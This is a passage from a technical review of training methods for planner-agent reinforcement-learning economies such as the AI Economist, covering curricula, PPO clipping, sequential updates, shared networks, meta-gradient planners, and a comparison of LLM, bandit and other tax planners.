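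The AI Economist delays its planner less strictly, letting it update throughout phase two while the entropy bonus keeps those updates from having much effect at first. Curry and colleagues' firms and government make no updates until their full range of actions is open. Until then, their untrained networks will usually choose fairly evenly, but this isn't guaranteed, so the consumers may see some prices much more often than others. An entropy bonus would push those choices towards an even spread.

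Curry and colleagues also use an entropy bonus, but each group's bonus begins when that group starts to learn. The coefficient starts at 0.5 and falls to a minimum of 0.1. When the government starts to learn, its bonus is at its highest and the consumers' may already be at its minimum, so the government, as the newest learner, acts the most randomly.

The exact schedule is unclear. The formula in the pseudocode is

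$$w(t) = \max\big(e^{-t/10{,}000},\; 0.1\big)$$

This starts at 1 and reaches 0.1 after about 23,000 training steps. If it multiplies the initial coefficient of 0.5, the coefficient ends at 0.05. If it is the coefficient itself, the starting value of 0.5 in the text is wrong. Either way, the bonus never disappears, so it still biases the final policies.

### How strong is the evidence?

The published experiments mostly test the recipe as a whole. An ablation would remove one component, keep everything else the same and compare the results. The 2021 paper reports no ablation of the labour schedule, the tax cap or the entropy schedule. For each component, the direct support is a statement by the people who developed it:

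| Component | What the developers reported | Data given with the statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour cost phased in | Agents can otherwise settle on doing nothing | None |
| Maximum tax phased in | High random taxes make it hard to learn to work, especially early on | None |
| Planner's entropy bonus | Good outcomes require it, and fading it too fast stops the planner improving | None |
| Curry and colleagues' full curriculum | Training collapses much more often without it | No counts |

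These reports deserve some weight because the researchers tried many settings. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues wrote that they tuned the learning rates by grid search and the curricula by a mixture of grid and manual search. That work must have produced many failed or weaker runs, but without those results readers can't tell which component helped most. Because the schedule was tuned for Gather-Trade-Build, it may also work poorly in another simulation.

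The 2020 and 2021 versions both produced higher welfare than the baseline taxes in the four-agent economy, although the agents made 16 updates per iteration in one and 40 in the other. The method therefore does not depend on that exact number. But the planner's entropy coefficient, the length of training and several other settings also changed, so comparing the versions cannot isolate the effect of any one setting.

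An early version of the Saez benchmark gives indirect support for keeping tax changes gradual. The benchmark sets taxes with Saez's formula, which needs an estimate of how strongly income responds to tax. Zheng and colleagues first tried to estimate this separately at each income level, but switched to a single estimate for all incomes because the separate estimates varied so much that training became unstable. This planner followed a formula and learned no policy, so erratic tax rules can disrupt the agents even without a second neural network.

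A curriculum alone may not stabilise training. Most of Curry and colleagues' runs without an export market still ended badly, so part of the stability in the runs with one came from the design of the simulation.

A convincing ablation would have to count collapses over many runs. If all ten runs with the curriculum succeeded, at least five of ten runs without it would have to collapse for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With three runs of each kind, even three collapses against none would not be significant. The runs without a curriculum should also get the same total number of training steps. Otherwise, phase one might help only because it gives the agents more practice.

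*ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer, general framework for simulations in which both the agents and their environment adapt. It cites the AI Economist as the origin of the two-level approach and keeps one of that system's main features, agents that observe the current rules. But it trains the two levels differently, using alternating gradient updates in which each learner improves against the latest policies of the others. The conference abstract mentions no curriculum or entropy schedule.

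In a tax simulator with households, firms, banks and a government, Evans and colleagues obtained much higher welfare than in the same economy without taxes. This suggests alternating updates can work in such an economy. It doesn't show that staged training is unnecessary, because the four-page abstract may omit details of the training and doesn't compare the method with the AI Economist's recipe.

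### A curriculum can choose the equilibrium

Even a curriculum that prevents collapse may influence which solution the learners reach. The restaurant game from the previous section is a simple example. The planner earns 2 if they meet at its favourite restaurant and 1 if they meet at the agent's favourite. Suppose the agent's preferences are the reverse and neither can see the other's choice in advance.

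If the agent trains first against a random planner, it learns to go to its own favourite. The planner then starts to learn, follows the agent there and gets a reward of 1. If the planner trains first against a random agent, it learns to go to its own favourite, the agent follows, and the planner gets a reward of 2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the order of training determines which one the two reach.

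In the AI Economist, the agents can respond to the current tax rates even though they trained first. But they enter phase two with behaviour they learned in an economy without taxes, including a division between builders and gatherers. The planner then looks for taxes that suit this economy. A different first phase might produce a different division of labour and lead the planner to different taxes.

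Curry and colleagues designed their curricula to avoid economies that shut down, but they acknowledge that this "may also introduce bias into which non-trivial solutions are reached". They think the variety of outcomes they found makes the method useful for exploring several solutions. That variety shows that the curriculum doesn't force every run to the same result. It can't show whether whole groups of solutions are missing, because training started with consumers and ended with the government in every run they report.

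In their ethics statement, they point out that equilibria can differ in welfare, equality and unemployment, so a training choice, such as the strength of the entropy bonus, can favour one equilibrium and the policy that goes with it. Training the firms before the consumers, or starting from different prices and wages, would directly test whether training choices affect the policy. If the government then learned different taxes, its recommendation would depend on the curriculum as well as on the economy.

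## Which changes to the individual learners reduce noise and drift?

Curricula control when each learner starts training and the conditions it faces. Other techniques change how a learner updates, so that it follows a less noisy gradient, changes its policy less in each update, or relies less on outdated information.

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from cooperative games, where the agents share one reward and the rules stay fixed. Common benchmarks are small StarCraft battles, simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints, and the card game Hanabi. The AI Economist and the economy of Curry and colleagues use several of these techniques with a learning planner: parallel simulation, learned baselines, PPO and weight sharing. Because both systems combine techniques, their results don't show how much each technique contributes. The effects of single techniques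 were measured in games without a planner.

### Noise in the gradient

A learner estimates its gradient by averaging over samples. For n independent samples with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Quadrupling the batch size halves the error. In the one-worker example, a tax 10 points above the optimum lowers revenue by 0.01, while the worker's exploration changes revenue by about 0.05. If the planner tries both rates 60 times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.0091, almost as large as the 0.01 loss it is trying to detect. With 240 trials of each rate, the standard error is 0.0046. But if the worker has not yet adapted to the tax rates, more trials only give the planner a more precise estimate of revenue before adaptation, when it needs the revenue after adaptation.

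Curry and colleagues obtained large batches by running many copies of their economy at once on a graphics processor (GPU), with one thread for each consumer, firm or government. They also trained the networks on the GPU, which avoided slow copying of data. Training took hours instead of days.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, measured the effect of batch size in StarCraft and a football simulator. In nearly all cases, performance was poor below some critical batch size, and much larger batches could waste samples without improving the result. Using all the data in each gradient step, rather than splitting it into smaller batches, gave the best results on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. Splitting it into four failed on every map selected for the test. The AI Economist splits its agents' data into 40 batches per iteration, so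 fewer and larger batches would be worth testing there.

Subtracting a learned baseline from the returns reduces gradient noise without extra data. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two actions that return 102 and 100. For the parameter that sets the log-odds of the better action, the two gradient samples are 51 and −50. Their average, 0.5, correctly favours the better action, but their standard deviation is 50.5. With a baseline of 101, both samples are exactly 0.5. If a tax increase then lowers both returns by 20 before the baseline adjusts, the samples become −9.5 and 10.5. Their average is still 0.5, and their standard deviation is 10, about a fifth of the original 50.5.

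Curry and colleagues also standardise the advantages:

$$\hat A = \frac{A - \text{mean}(A)}{\text{std}(A)}$$

Standardising the advantages helps the worker whose tax has just doubled. The worker's outdated value function gave both actions negative advantages, −0.14 for the better one and −0.16 for the worse. In a batch with equal numbers of both, standardising turns these into +1 and −1. This works only if the value function's error is about the same throughout the batch. Standardising can also magnify noise. In an economy where nobody works, taxes make no difference, but standardising still scales any chance variation in the planner's advantages up to the usual size.

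Rewards in an economy can differ greatly in size. Curry and colleagues list scaling factors of 5 for consumers, 30,000 for firms and 1,000 for the government, presumably as divisors. A firm that exports 100 units at a price of 1,000 takes in 100,000, which dividing by 30,000 would reduce to about 3.3. They also scale some of the networks' inputs and enter very large ones, such as budgets, digit by digit.

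A constant factor cannot adjust when returns change during training. Yu and colleagues instead standardise the value function's targets with a running average and standard deviation. In their tests, this never hurt performance and often improved it substantially, especially in a navigation game where returns ranged from below −200 to 0. It might also suit a planner-agent system, because each tax change shifts the agents' returns.

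Gradient clipping limits the damage from a single unusual batch. Curry and colleagues cap the gradient's length at 2, so a gradient of length 10 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its length. The cap also weakens the update when the unusual event is useful, such as the first time an agent profits from a house.

### Limits on how far each policy moves

A precise gradient can still move a policy too far for the other learners to follow. PPO limits this with the ratio r between an action's new and old probabilities:

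$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 and ε is 0.2. The objective stops improving once the action's probability rises above 0.6 if the action turned out well, or falls below 0.4 if it turned out badly. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty for moves in the wrong direction, so later steps can reverse them.

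Clipping in PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside the range 1 ± ε, but the ratio can still leave that range. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios of up to 1.6 with ε = 0.3, and the ratios spread further apart with more passes over the same data.

Even if every learner stays within its limit, their joint behaviour can change much more. The probability of a combination of independent actions is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply too. The table gives the worst case, where every learner makes its recorded action 20 per cent more likely:

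| Economy | Learners, including the planner | Joint ratio at ε = 0.2 | ε that keeps the joint ratio at 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Economist, 4 agents | 5 | 2.5 | 0.037 |
| AI Economist, 10 agents | 11 | 7.4 | 0.017 |
| Curry and colleagues | 111 | about 600 million | 0.0016 |

Sun and colleagues derived a bound for cooperative agents that update simultaneously with separate ratios. They measure the total change α by adding up each policy's total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, averaged over states. If the surrogate objective U_j estimates the gain from agent j's update, then the improvement in any agent k's return satisfies

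$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big]$$

where ξ is the largest possible advantage. If each ratio stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, each policy contributes at most ε to α. To hold the total at δ, each of N agents therefore gets a limit of δ/N.

The bound supports taking smaller steps with larger groups, but it can't guarantee improvement in practice. The estimated gains total at most 2ξα. With four agents and the AI Economist's discount factor of 0.998, the penalty is about 2,000 times that maximum, however small the update.

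The experiments are more persuasive. With ε fixed at 0.1, Sun and colleagues found that the total change grew almost in proportion to the number of StarCraft agents. An ε of 0.1 gave the best returns on four maps, while returns at 0.5 and 1 soon stopped improving, especially with 10 or 27 agents. They recommend values of about 0.03 to 0.08 for large groups, but found 0.01 too small for groups of 5 and 8. Yu and colleagues likewise advise keeping ε below 0.2. In their tests, agents trained with an ε of 0.05 learned more slowly on some maps but more steadily.

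Curry and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 or 0.2 with 111 learners, well above what either rule would suggest for that many. This may do little harm among the consumers, because each of the hundred hardly affects the others. The government's tax changes affect everyone, so its policy is the natural place to try a tighter limit.

### Updating one learner at a time

Instead of shrinking every step, the learners can take turns, with each one accounting for the updates before its own. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a version of PPO called HAPPO that does this without collecting new data after each turn. Agent m multiplies the advantage of every recorded sample by

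$$M = \prod_{k<m} \frac{\pi_k^{\text{new}}(a_k \mid s)}{\pi_k^{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s)}$$

where k runs over the agents that have already updated. If two of them each made their recorded action 20 per cent more likely, the sample counts 1.44 times as much. For cooperative games, *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that updates of this kind in random order never lower the shared return and converge to a set of Nash equilibria.

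Taking turns does not always help. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, compared four PPO variants on nine StarCraft maps, with shared weights throughout. The figures are median win rates averaged over the maps:

| Method | Updates | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO | Simultaneous | 88.7% |
| CoPPO | Simultaneous, weighted by the other agents' changes | 90.5% |
| HAPPO | In turn | 81.9% |
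| A2PO | In turn, with further corrections | 96.9% |

HAPPO's guarantee covers the team but not each agent's update, so one agent's update can undo part of another's gain. Wang and colleagues' A2PO also adjusts the estimates of later rewards to account for the updates already made. It gives agents that update early a narrower clipping range, because their changes affect every agent that updates later. For example, four agents might get ranges of 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2, in update order.

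The product M can itself add noise. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) trained HAPPO on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, and the variance of the weighted advantages reached a million for agents late in the update order. Replacing M with 1 whenever it exceeded 1 kept the variance near 1 in their tests but added some bias. With half the usual number of parallel simulations, this clipped version beat HAPPO in five of six environments, and with a quarter it did so in four. Le and Ta add that high variance does not always destabilise training and can sometimes help exploration.

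The guarantees require a single reward that every update can raise, so they don't extend to a planner and self-interested agents. For example, a tax increase can improve welfare while making some agents worse off. Wang and colleagues included some tasks with partly conflicting interests, but none had a learner that sets the rules.

The pseudocode of Curry and colleagues updates consumers, then firms, then the government from the same data. It has no correction like M, so each group learns as if the groups updated before it had not changed. Adding one would let the government account for the consumers' latest update, but not for how they will keep adapting to its new taxes.

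Taking turns also prevents the updates from running in parallel, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) points out. This would matter little for Curry and colleagues, who have only three networks to update because all their consumers share one network and all their firms share another.

The best order for updating the agents is uncertain. Le and Ta saw little difference between fixed and random update orders on two robot tasks where all agents act at once. In *SeeUPO* (2026), which trains language-model agents that act one after another, a random update order failed because it did not depend on the order in which they act. The AI Economist's planner sets taxes before the agents respond, so a random update order could be a poor choice there too.

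### Critics that see every agent's actions

A centralised critic is a value function with everyone's actions as inputs, so it doesn't have to average over what the other learners usually do:

$$Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

In the earlier example of an agent walking towards stone, an ordinary critic has to relearn the value of the walk when a rival starts getting there first more often. A centralised critic learns one value for when the rival also goes for the stone and another for when it doesn't. The immediate reward in each case stays the same, but later rewards still depend on everyone's changing policies. The agents need the critic only during training, so they can still act on their own observations.

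How much a better-informed critic helps depends on what the agents can't see. Yu and colleagues trained agents with PPO, using either local critics or critics that see information hidden from the agents, though not everyone's current actions. In Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards and the maximum score is 25, five players averaged 23.04 with the better-informed critics and 20.75 with local ones. With two players, the averages were 23.89 and 24.00 respectively. The two kinds of critic performed similarly on most StarCraft maps, and Sun and colleagues found the same on four maps. They note that a centralised critic removes bias but can make the policy gradient noisier.

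More inputs do not necessarily make a better critic. On StarCraft maps with many agents, Yu and colleagues got poor results from joining all the agents' observations into one long input. Combining the agent's own observation with a summary of the whole battle worked better.

The AI Economist gives each value function its learner's own observations. For the agents, these include the current tax rates, which removes one cause of outdated values. In the one-worker example, a value function with the tax rate as an input can learn to predict 0.32 at 20 per cent and 0.18 at 40 per cent, and doesn't have to relearn when the planner switches between them. Adding the other agents' actions as inputs would help with changes in their behaviour. Self-interested agents would each need a separate value estimate, because their rewards differ.

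### Stored experience

Foerster and colleagues labelled stored experience with a "fingerprint" made up of the training iteration and the exploration rate at that time. For networks without memory, the fingerprint greatly improved StarCraft results, while reweighting old samples helped only slightly.

In a planner-agent system, the tax rates would be a useful part of such a label, but it would also need the stage of training, because agents that have just learned to build respond to a 30 per cent tax differently from experienced ones.

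On-policy methods such as PPO largely avoid the problem because they learn only from the latest batch. Foerster and colleagues explain that a learner without stored experience can gradually track the other agents' policies. The AI Economist's agents learn from each decision only once before the system discards it. But on-policy methods need new simulations for every iteration.

Even the latest batch goes out of date if a learner reuses it too often. On difficult StarCraft maps, Yu and colleagues got good results with 5 or 10 passes over each batch but consistently worse ones with 15. They suspect that more passes let the agents' policies change too much between batches.

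### One network for many agents

When agents share a network, as in the AI Economist, each agent's experience trains all of them. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes this as multiplying the batch size by the number of matching agents. In the four-agent AI Economist, the shared network learns from 24,000 decisions instead of the 6,000 made by each agent, which would halve the standard error if the agents' samples were independent.

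Agents in one economy face the same prices and taxes, so their errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the average over N agents has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

At ρ = 0.5, four agents provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and 100 agents provide only as much as two. Extra copies of the economy would reduce the noise much more than extra agents in the same copy.

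Sharing weights also makes the agents change together. Suppose each update shifts an agent's labour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. For 100 agents, the standard deviation of total labour is 1 if the shifts are independent but 10 if they are identical, so the planner's tax revenue swings much more. If stone is expensive, one update could send too many agents to gather it, and the next could send them all back. Le and Ta point out that with shared weights, one agent's bad update can also harm the others. When they gave HAPPO shared weights, some runs on one hard StarCraft map did not converge.

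A shared network can also make agents too similar. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, tested this with two simple repeated games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same. With 16 agents, the average rewards were:

| Network | Different actions pay | Identical actions pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate for each agent | 0.64 | 0.07 |
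| Shared | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Shared, with each agent's identity as an input | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Adding an identity input did not fix the problem, because updates that helped one agent specialise often conflicted with another's. Tessera and colleagues reduced this conflict by using a second network to generate separate weights for each agent. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) uses fewer resources by sharing most of the network and letting each agent adjust how strongly it uses different parts of the weights. Both groups report competitive results on cooperative benchmarks.

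Conflict between gradients may not be the whole explanation. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares one network with several for a single agent whose task changes in stages. The shared network lost its advantage as the stages required increasingly different behaviour, and neither larger networks nor methods that remove gradient conflicts closed the gap. The paper instead attributes this to "gradient dilution", in which one network has to spread its learning over too many behaviours.

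The AI Economist's agents specialised even though they shared a network, because its inputs include each agent's skill and possessions, which suit different agents to different work. Curry and colleagues likewise give their shared firm network each firm's identity and production technology, so that firms can behave differently. Separate networks would be more useful where agents have similar inputs but need different roles. For example, equally skilled agents could each earn more if some gathered and others built.

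## Are there steadier ways to train the planner than policy gradients?

Even without noise, a policy gradient can give the planner poor information, because it credits a rule only with the reward that follows in the same episode. If agents change their behaviour only after training for several episodes, the benefit of a good rule comes too late to be credited to it. Some alternatives calculate how a rule will change the agents' learning. Others try a rule, let the agents adapt and record the result. The second approach has worked more dependably in published comparisons, at least when the planner has only a few numbers to choose.

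### Differentiating through the agents' learning

A meta-gradient is a planner gradient computed by differentiating through the agents' own learning updates. Suppose an agent with weights θ and reward U takes one gradient step of size α under the rules η:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta, \eta)$$

The new weights θ′ depend on the rules because the rules affect the agent's reward. If W is the planner's reward, the chain rule gives

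$$\frac{dW}{d\eta} = \frac{\partial W}{\partial \eta} + \Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} W, \qquad \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha\,\nabla_\eta \nabla_\theta U$$

The product on the right measures how the rules change the agent's update and how that update changes the planner's reward. With several agents, there is one such product for each.

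In the one-worker example, the update is l′ = l + α(1 − t − l), so each unit of tax lowers the next amount of labour by α. The gradient of revenue is then l′ − αt. If α = 1, the worker reaches its best response in one step and the planner gets the correct gradient, 1 − 2t. If α = 0.1, the planner's gradient includes only a tenth of the response. Looking M updates ahead raises the share it includes to k = 1 − (1 − α)^M, and the tax settles at 1/(1 + k), as it did for a worker that responded too weakly:

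| Updates the planner looks ahead (α = 0.1) | Share of the response included | Tax | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 0.249 |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 0.250 |

The bias arises because the tax also raises revenue directly. If the planner's reward depended only on what the worker did, a short look-ahead would shrink the gradient without changing its sign.

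### From matrix games to MetaGrad

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner this way in games where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. After seeing their choices, the planner adds a reward or penalty to each player's payoff. It tries to raise the total of the original payoffs. The rewards and penalties affect this total only by changing what the players learn, so an ordinary policy gradient gives the planner no learning signal.

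In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player always earns 1 more by defecting, but this lowers the total by 2. The planner anticipates one gradient step by each player. A bonus for cooperating makes that step favour cooperation, which raises the total, so the planner's gradient increases the bonus. Once the bonus exceeds 1, each player earns more by cooperating than by defecting.

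Baumann and colleagues also tested Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

| Planner | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Knows the exact value functions | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
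| Estimates the values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Exact, then switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In a complex simulation, exact values are unavailable and have to be estimated. Estimating them made the planner pay out more, 3.31 per round in the prisoner's dilemma compared with 0.77 with exact values. Cooperation survived without the planner only in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium.

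In 2020, Jiachen Yang and colleagues developed LIO, a method in which neural-network agents learn to reward one another. It works only if some of the agents use it. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead has a central planner set the incentives. Its method, MetaGrad, requires agents' rewards to vary smoothly with those incentives. Taxes with brackets meet this requirement because the tax an agent owes is a smooth function of the rates.

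In each MetaGrad iteration, the agents first update their policies on data collected under the current incentives. The updated agents then play a new episode, and the planner adjusts its incentives using the reward from that episode and the gradient through the agents' update. The agents learn from the same episode in the next iteration, so the look-ahead needs no extra simulation. Yang and colleagues looked one update ahead in all their experiments.

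MetaGrad was first tested on Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the planner's best possible result is about 26. Three agents earn 30 between them, the other two lose 2 between them, and the planner gives those two slightly more than 2 between them. MetaGrad reached this optimum. A standard reinforcement-learning planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for its settings.

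The difference was smaller in Gather-Trade-Build, which Yang and colleagues ran on a 15 × 15 map with 100-step episodes. Without a curriculum, MetaGrad achieved higher welfare than both the standard planner and the US federal tax rates. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can earn something at any tax rate, so a standard planner always gets some learning signal, whereas in Escape Room incentives that are slightly too small have no effect.

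With a curriculum, MetaGrad still did better than the standard planner, but welfare dropped abruptly in one of its four runs. The standard planner did not beat the federal rates, contrary to what Zheng and colleagues found with the AI Economist. Yang and colleagues rebuilt that system from published information and used much shorter episodes, so this result may not apply to the original.

One of these runs also shows a temporary welfare gain in a large simulation. Early in training, MetaGrad raised taxes on skilled agents until incomes were nearly equal. Welfare was higher at episode 1,300 than at episodes 8,900 and 100,000, but the agents were already learning to work less. Productivity reached its lowest point near episode 8,900, then recovered as the planner changed the taxes. A planner that looks only one update ahead misses most of a fall like this.

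### What a longer look-ahead costs

Looking further ahead means keeping a record of every agent update in between, which is called unrolling. For a network with a million weights at four bytes each, the weights from 1,000 updates take up 4 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results for each batch. The Good Shepherd (Balaguer et al.) unrolled all 50 learning steps in one version, but each policy in its matrix games was only five probabilities.

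The gradient can also vanish when backpropagating through many updates. With α = 0.1, the worker keeps 90 per cent of its previous labour at each step. A tax change that applied only during the first of 50 updates would affect final labour 0.6 per cent as much as the same change during the last. Noise in the estimates can easily hide an effect that small.

Finally, the planner needs to know how the agents learn. MetaGrad uses the agents' weights and gradients, which a government cannot observe in real taxpayers. Baumann et al. and Yang et al. both suggest fitting a model of each agent to its observed actions, but errors in that model would then affect the planner.

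### Implicit gradients and penalties

An implicit gradient avoids unrolling by differentiating the condition that the agents are at equilibrium. This works only if there is one equilibrium and it changes smoothly with the rules. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) meets this requirement by selecting the equilibrium with the highest entropy, but computing the exact gradient is impractical in large problems. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) replaces a large number of agents with one average population, then differentiates this simpler game.

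A penalty method needs neither unrolling nor second derivatives. It optimises the rules together with a provisional version of the agents' behaviour, and subtracts a penalty for any reward that the agents would give up by behaving that way. For the one worker, the objective is

$$L(t, l) = t\,l - \lambda\big[U(t, l^*) - U(t, l)\big], \qquad l^* = 1 - t$$

The bracket is the gap between the worker's best possible utility and its utility at the provisional labour l. A higher tax lowers utility in proportion to labour, so the gap grows at the rate l − l*. The gradient with respect to the tax is therefore

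$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = l - \lambda\,(l - l^*)$$

For any given tax, L is highest at l = l* + t/λ. Substituting this into the gradient gives l − t, which approaches the correct value, 1 − 2t, as λ grows. The gradient therefore includes the response term, although the method only compares labour at two points. The tax settles at 67 per cent for λ = 2, 52.6 per cent for λ = 10 and 50.3 per cent for λ = 100. A larger λ makes the answer more accurate but the objective steeper, so the learning steps have to be smaller.

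Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extended this to two agents with opposed interests. Their algorithm, PANDA, adds up what each agent could gain by best-responding to the other and uses the total as the penalty. The total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and entropy bonuses for both agents ensure that there is only one such equilibrium. They prove that PANDA converges to a point where the planner's gradient is almost zero, and note that MetaGrad has no such guarantee.

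PANDA's guarantee improves on proofs that treat the agents' side as a single maximisation problem. However, it holds only when one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in Gather-Trade-Build both sides of a trade can gain.

Wei and colleagues enforce their constraint on the followers' returns with a similar penalty, but recalculate its weight at every step. The weight falls to zero when the leader's gradient is already closing the gap fast enough. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune the weight, but still has to choose how fast the gap must close.

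*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a planner that adjusts incentives slowly using the gradient of the social cost, without estimating the agents' response. The process converges for any agent learning rule that eventually tracks the equilibrium. Like the result of Maheshwari and colleagues, this one doesn't cover a planner whose reward depends directly on the tax.

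### Planners that only compare results

If the agents' learning is a black box, the planner can still compare the outcomes of different rules. Balaguer and colleagues did this in the black-box version of the Good Shepherd, using an evolution strategy. It moves the planner's weights ψ towards whichever of N slightly altered copies did best:

$$\nabla_\psi W \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} W(\psi + \sigma\epsilon_n)\,\epsilon_n$$

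Here ε_n is a random direction and σ is the size of the change. Once the worker has fully adapted, revenue is 0.2475 at a tax of 55 per cent and 0.2275 at 65 per cent. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives −0.2, exactly the full gradient at 60 per cent. The method needs no information about how the worker learns, but every copy requires a separate inner loop, and noise grows with the number of weights.

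A bandit algorithm keeps a list of rules and learns the average payoff of each. An ε-greedy bandit usually picks the rule with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to the averages of rules it has seldom tried, then picks the rule with the highest total. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each rule, given the results so far, and picks the rule with the highest draw. These methods suit short lists, because a basic bandit learns nothing about a 35 per cent tax from trying a 30 per cent tax. It could not try all of the AI Economist's 1.8 billion possible tax schedules.

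A language model can also act as the planner. The prompt describes the problem and lists the rules tried so far with their results, and the model proposes the next rule. Its weights stay fixed, so only the prompt changes between proposals.

### A direct comparison

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, compared seven planners in three simulations, with 10 random seeds each:

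- **Harvest:** Seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. The planner sets three tax rates that depend on how many apples an agent has recently picked.
- **Clean Up:** Seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. The planner sets separate rewards for picking, cleaning and doing anything else.
- **Contextual Escape Room:** Five agents face three levers, and two of them must go to whichever lever is active. The planner sets a reward for each of the five places an agent can go.

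For every planner except MetaGrad, the agents trained under each proposed rule for a fixed number of "convergence episodes" before the researchers measured the rule's payoff. In Harvest and Clean Up, the agents had already trained under 27 different rules. They were reset to the same starting weights for each proposal, then trained for 5 episodes in Harvest and 20 in Clean Up. In Contextual Escape Room, the agents started from scratch and trained for 2,000 episodes according to the text, but 500 according to the settings table.

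Payoffs are apples per agent in Harvest and Clean Up, and the agents' total reward per step in Contextual Escape Room, where the maximum is 28. The table shows means and standard errors, with the average number of measured steps before a run met a rolling-window test of convergence:

| Planner | Harvest payoff | Harvest steps | Clean Up payoff | Clean Up steps | Escape Room payoff | Escape Room steps |
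| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 ± 0.7 | 36,000 | 35.6 ± 0.7 | 90,000 | 25.3 ± 1.7 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 ± 2.4 | 51,000 | 39.2 ± 2.2 | 89,000 | 24.4 ± 1.6 | 34 |
| AI Economist | 44.7 ± 0.7 | 984,000 | 43.9 ± 1.0 | 2,465,000 | 23.5 ± 0.5 | 5,050 |
| ε-greedy bandit | 44.0 ± 0.4 | 587,000 | 38.2 ± 1.1 | 2,003,000 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 4,840 |
| UCB bandit | 47.5 ± 0.1 | 1,574,000 | 25.9 ± 0.6 | Did not converge | 26.4 ± 0.1 | 4,301 |
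| Thompson sampling | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 2,195,000 | 26.6 ± 0.5 | Did not converge | 25.1 ± 0.2 | 8,126 |
| MetaGrad | 16.5 ± 2.1 | Did not converge | 16.4 ± 0.2 | Did not converge | 2.5 ± 3.3 | Did not converge |

The language models needed far fewer steps in every environment, and their final payoffs were competitive except on Clean Up. On Harvest, the ε-greedy bandit matched the AI Economist's planner with about 60 per cent as many steps. UCB got the highest payoff there, but it had to try each of its 1,331 rules once before it could choose among them. The same first pass on Clean Up would take about 4 million measured steps, which may be why UCB didn't converge there.

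The AI Economist's planner did best on Clean Up. Agents behave sensibly there only if the reward for "anything else" is close to zero, so most of the bandits' reward combinations were useless. The AI Economist's network sets each reward separately, and it quickly moved the "anything else" reward near zero. It also raised the cleaning reward to about 2.75, while Gemini typically stopped near 2. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the language models avoided extreme values and tended to make small changes to earlier proposals.

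Both language models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so their shortfall on Clean Up may no longer apply.

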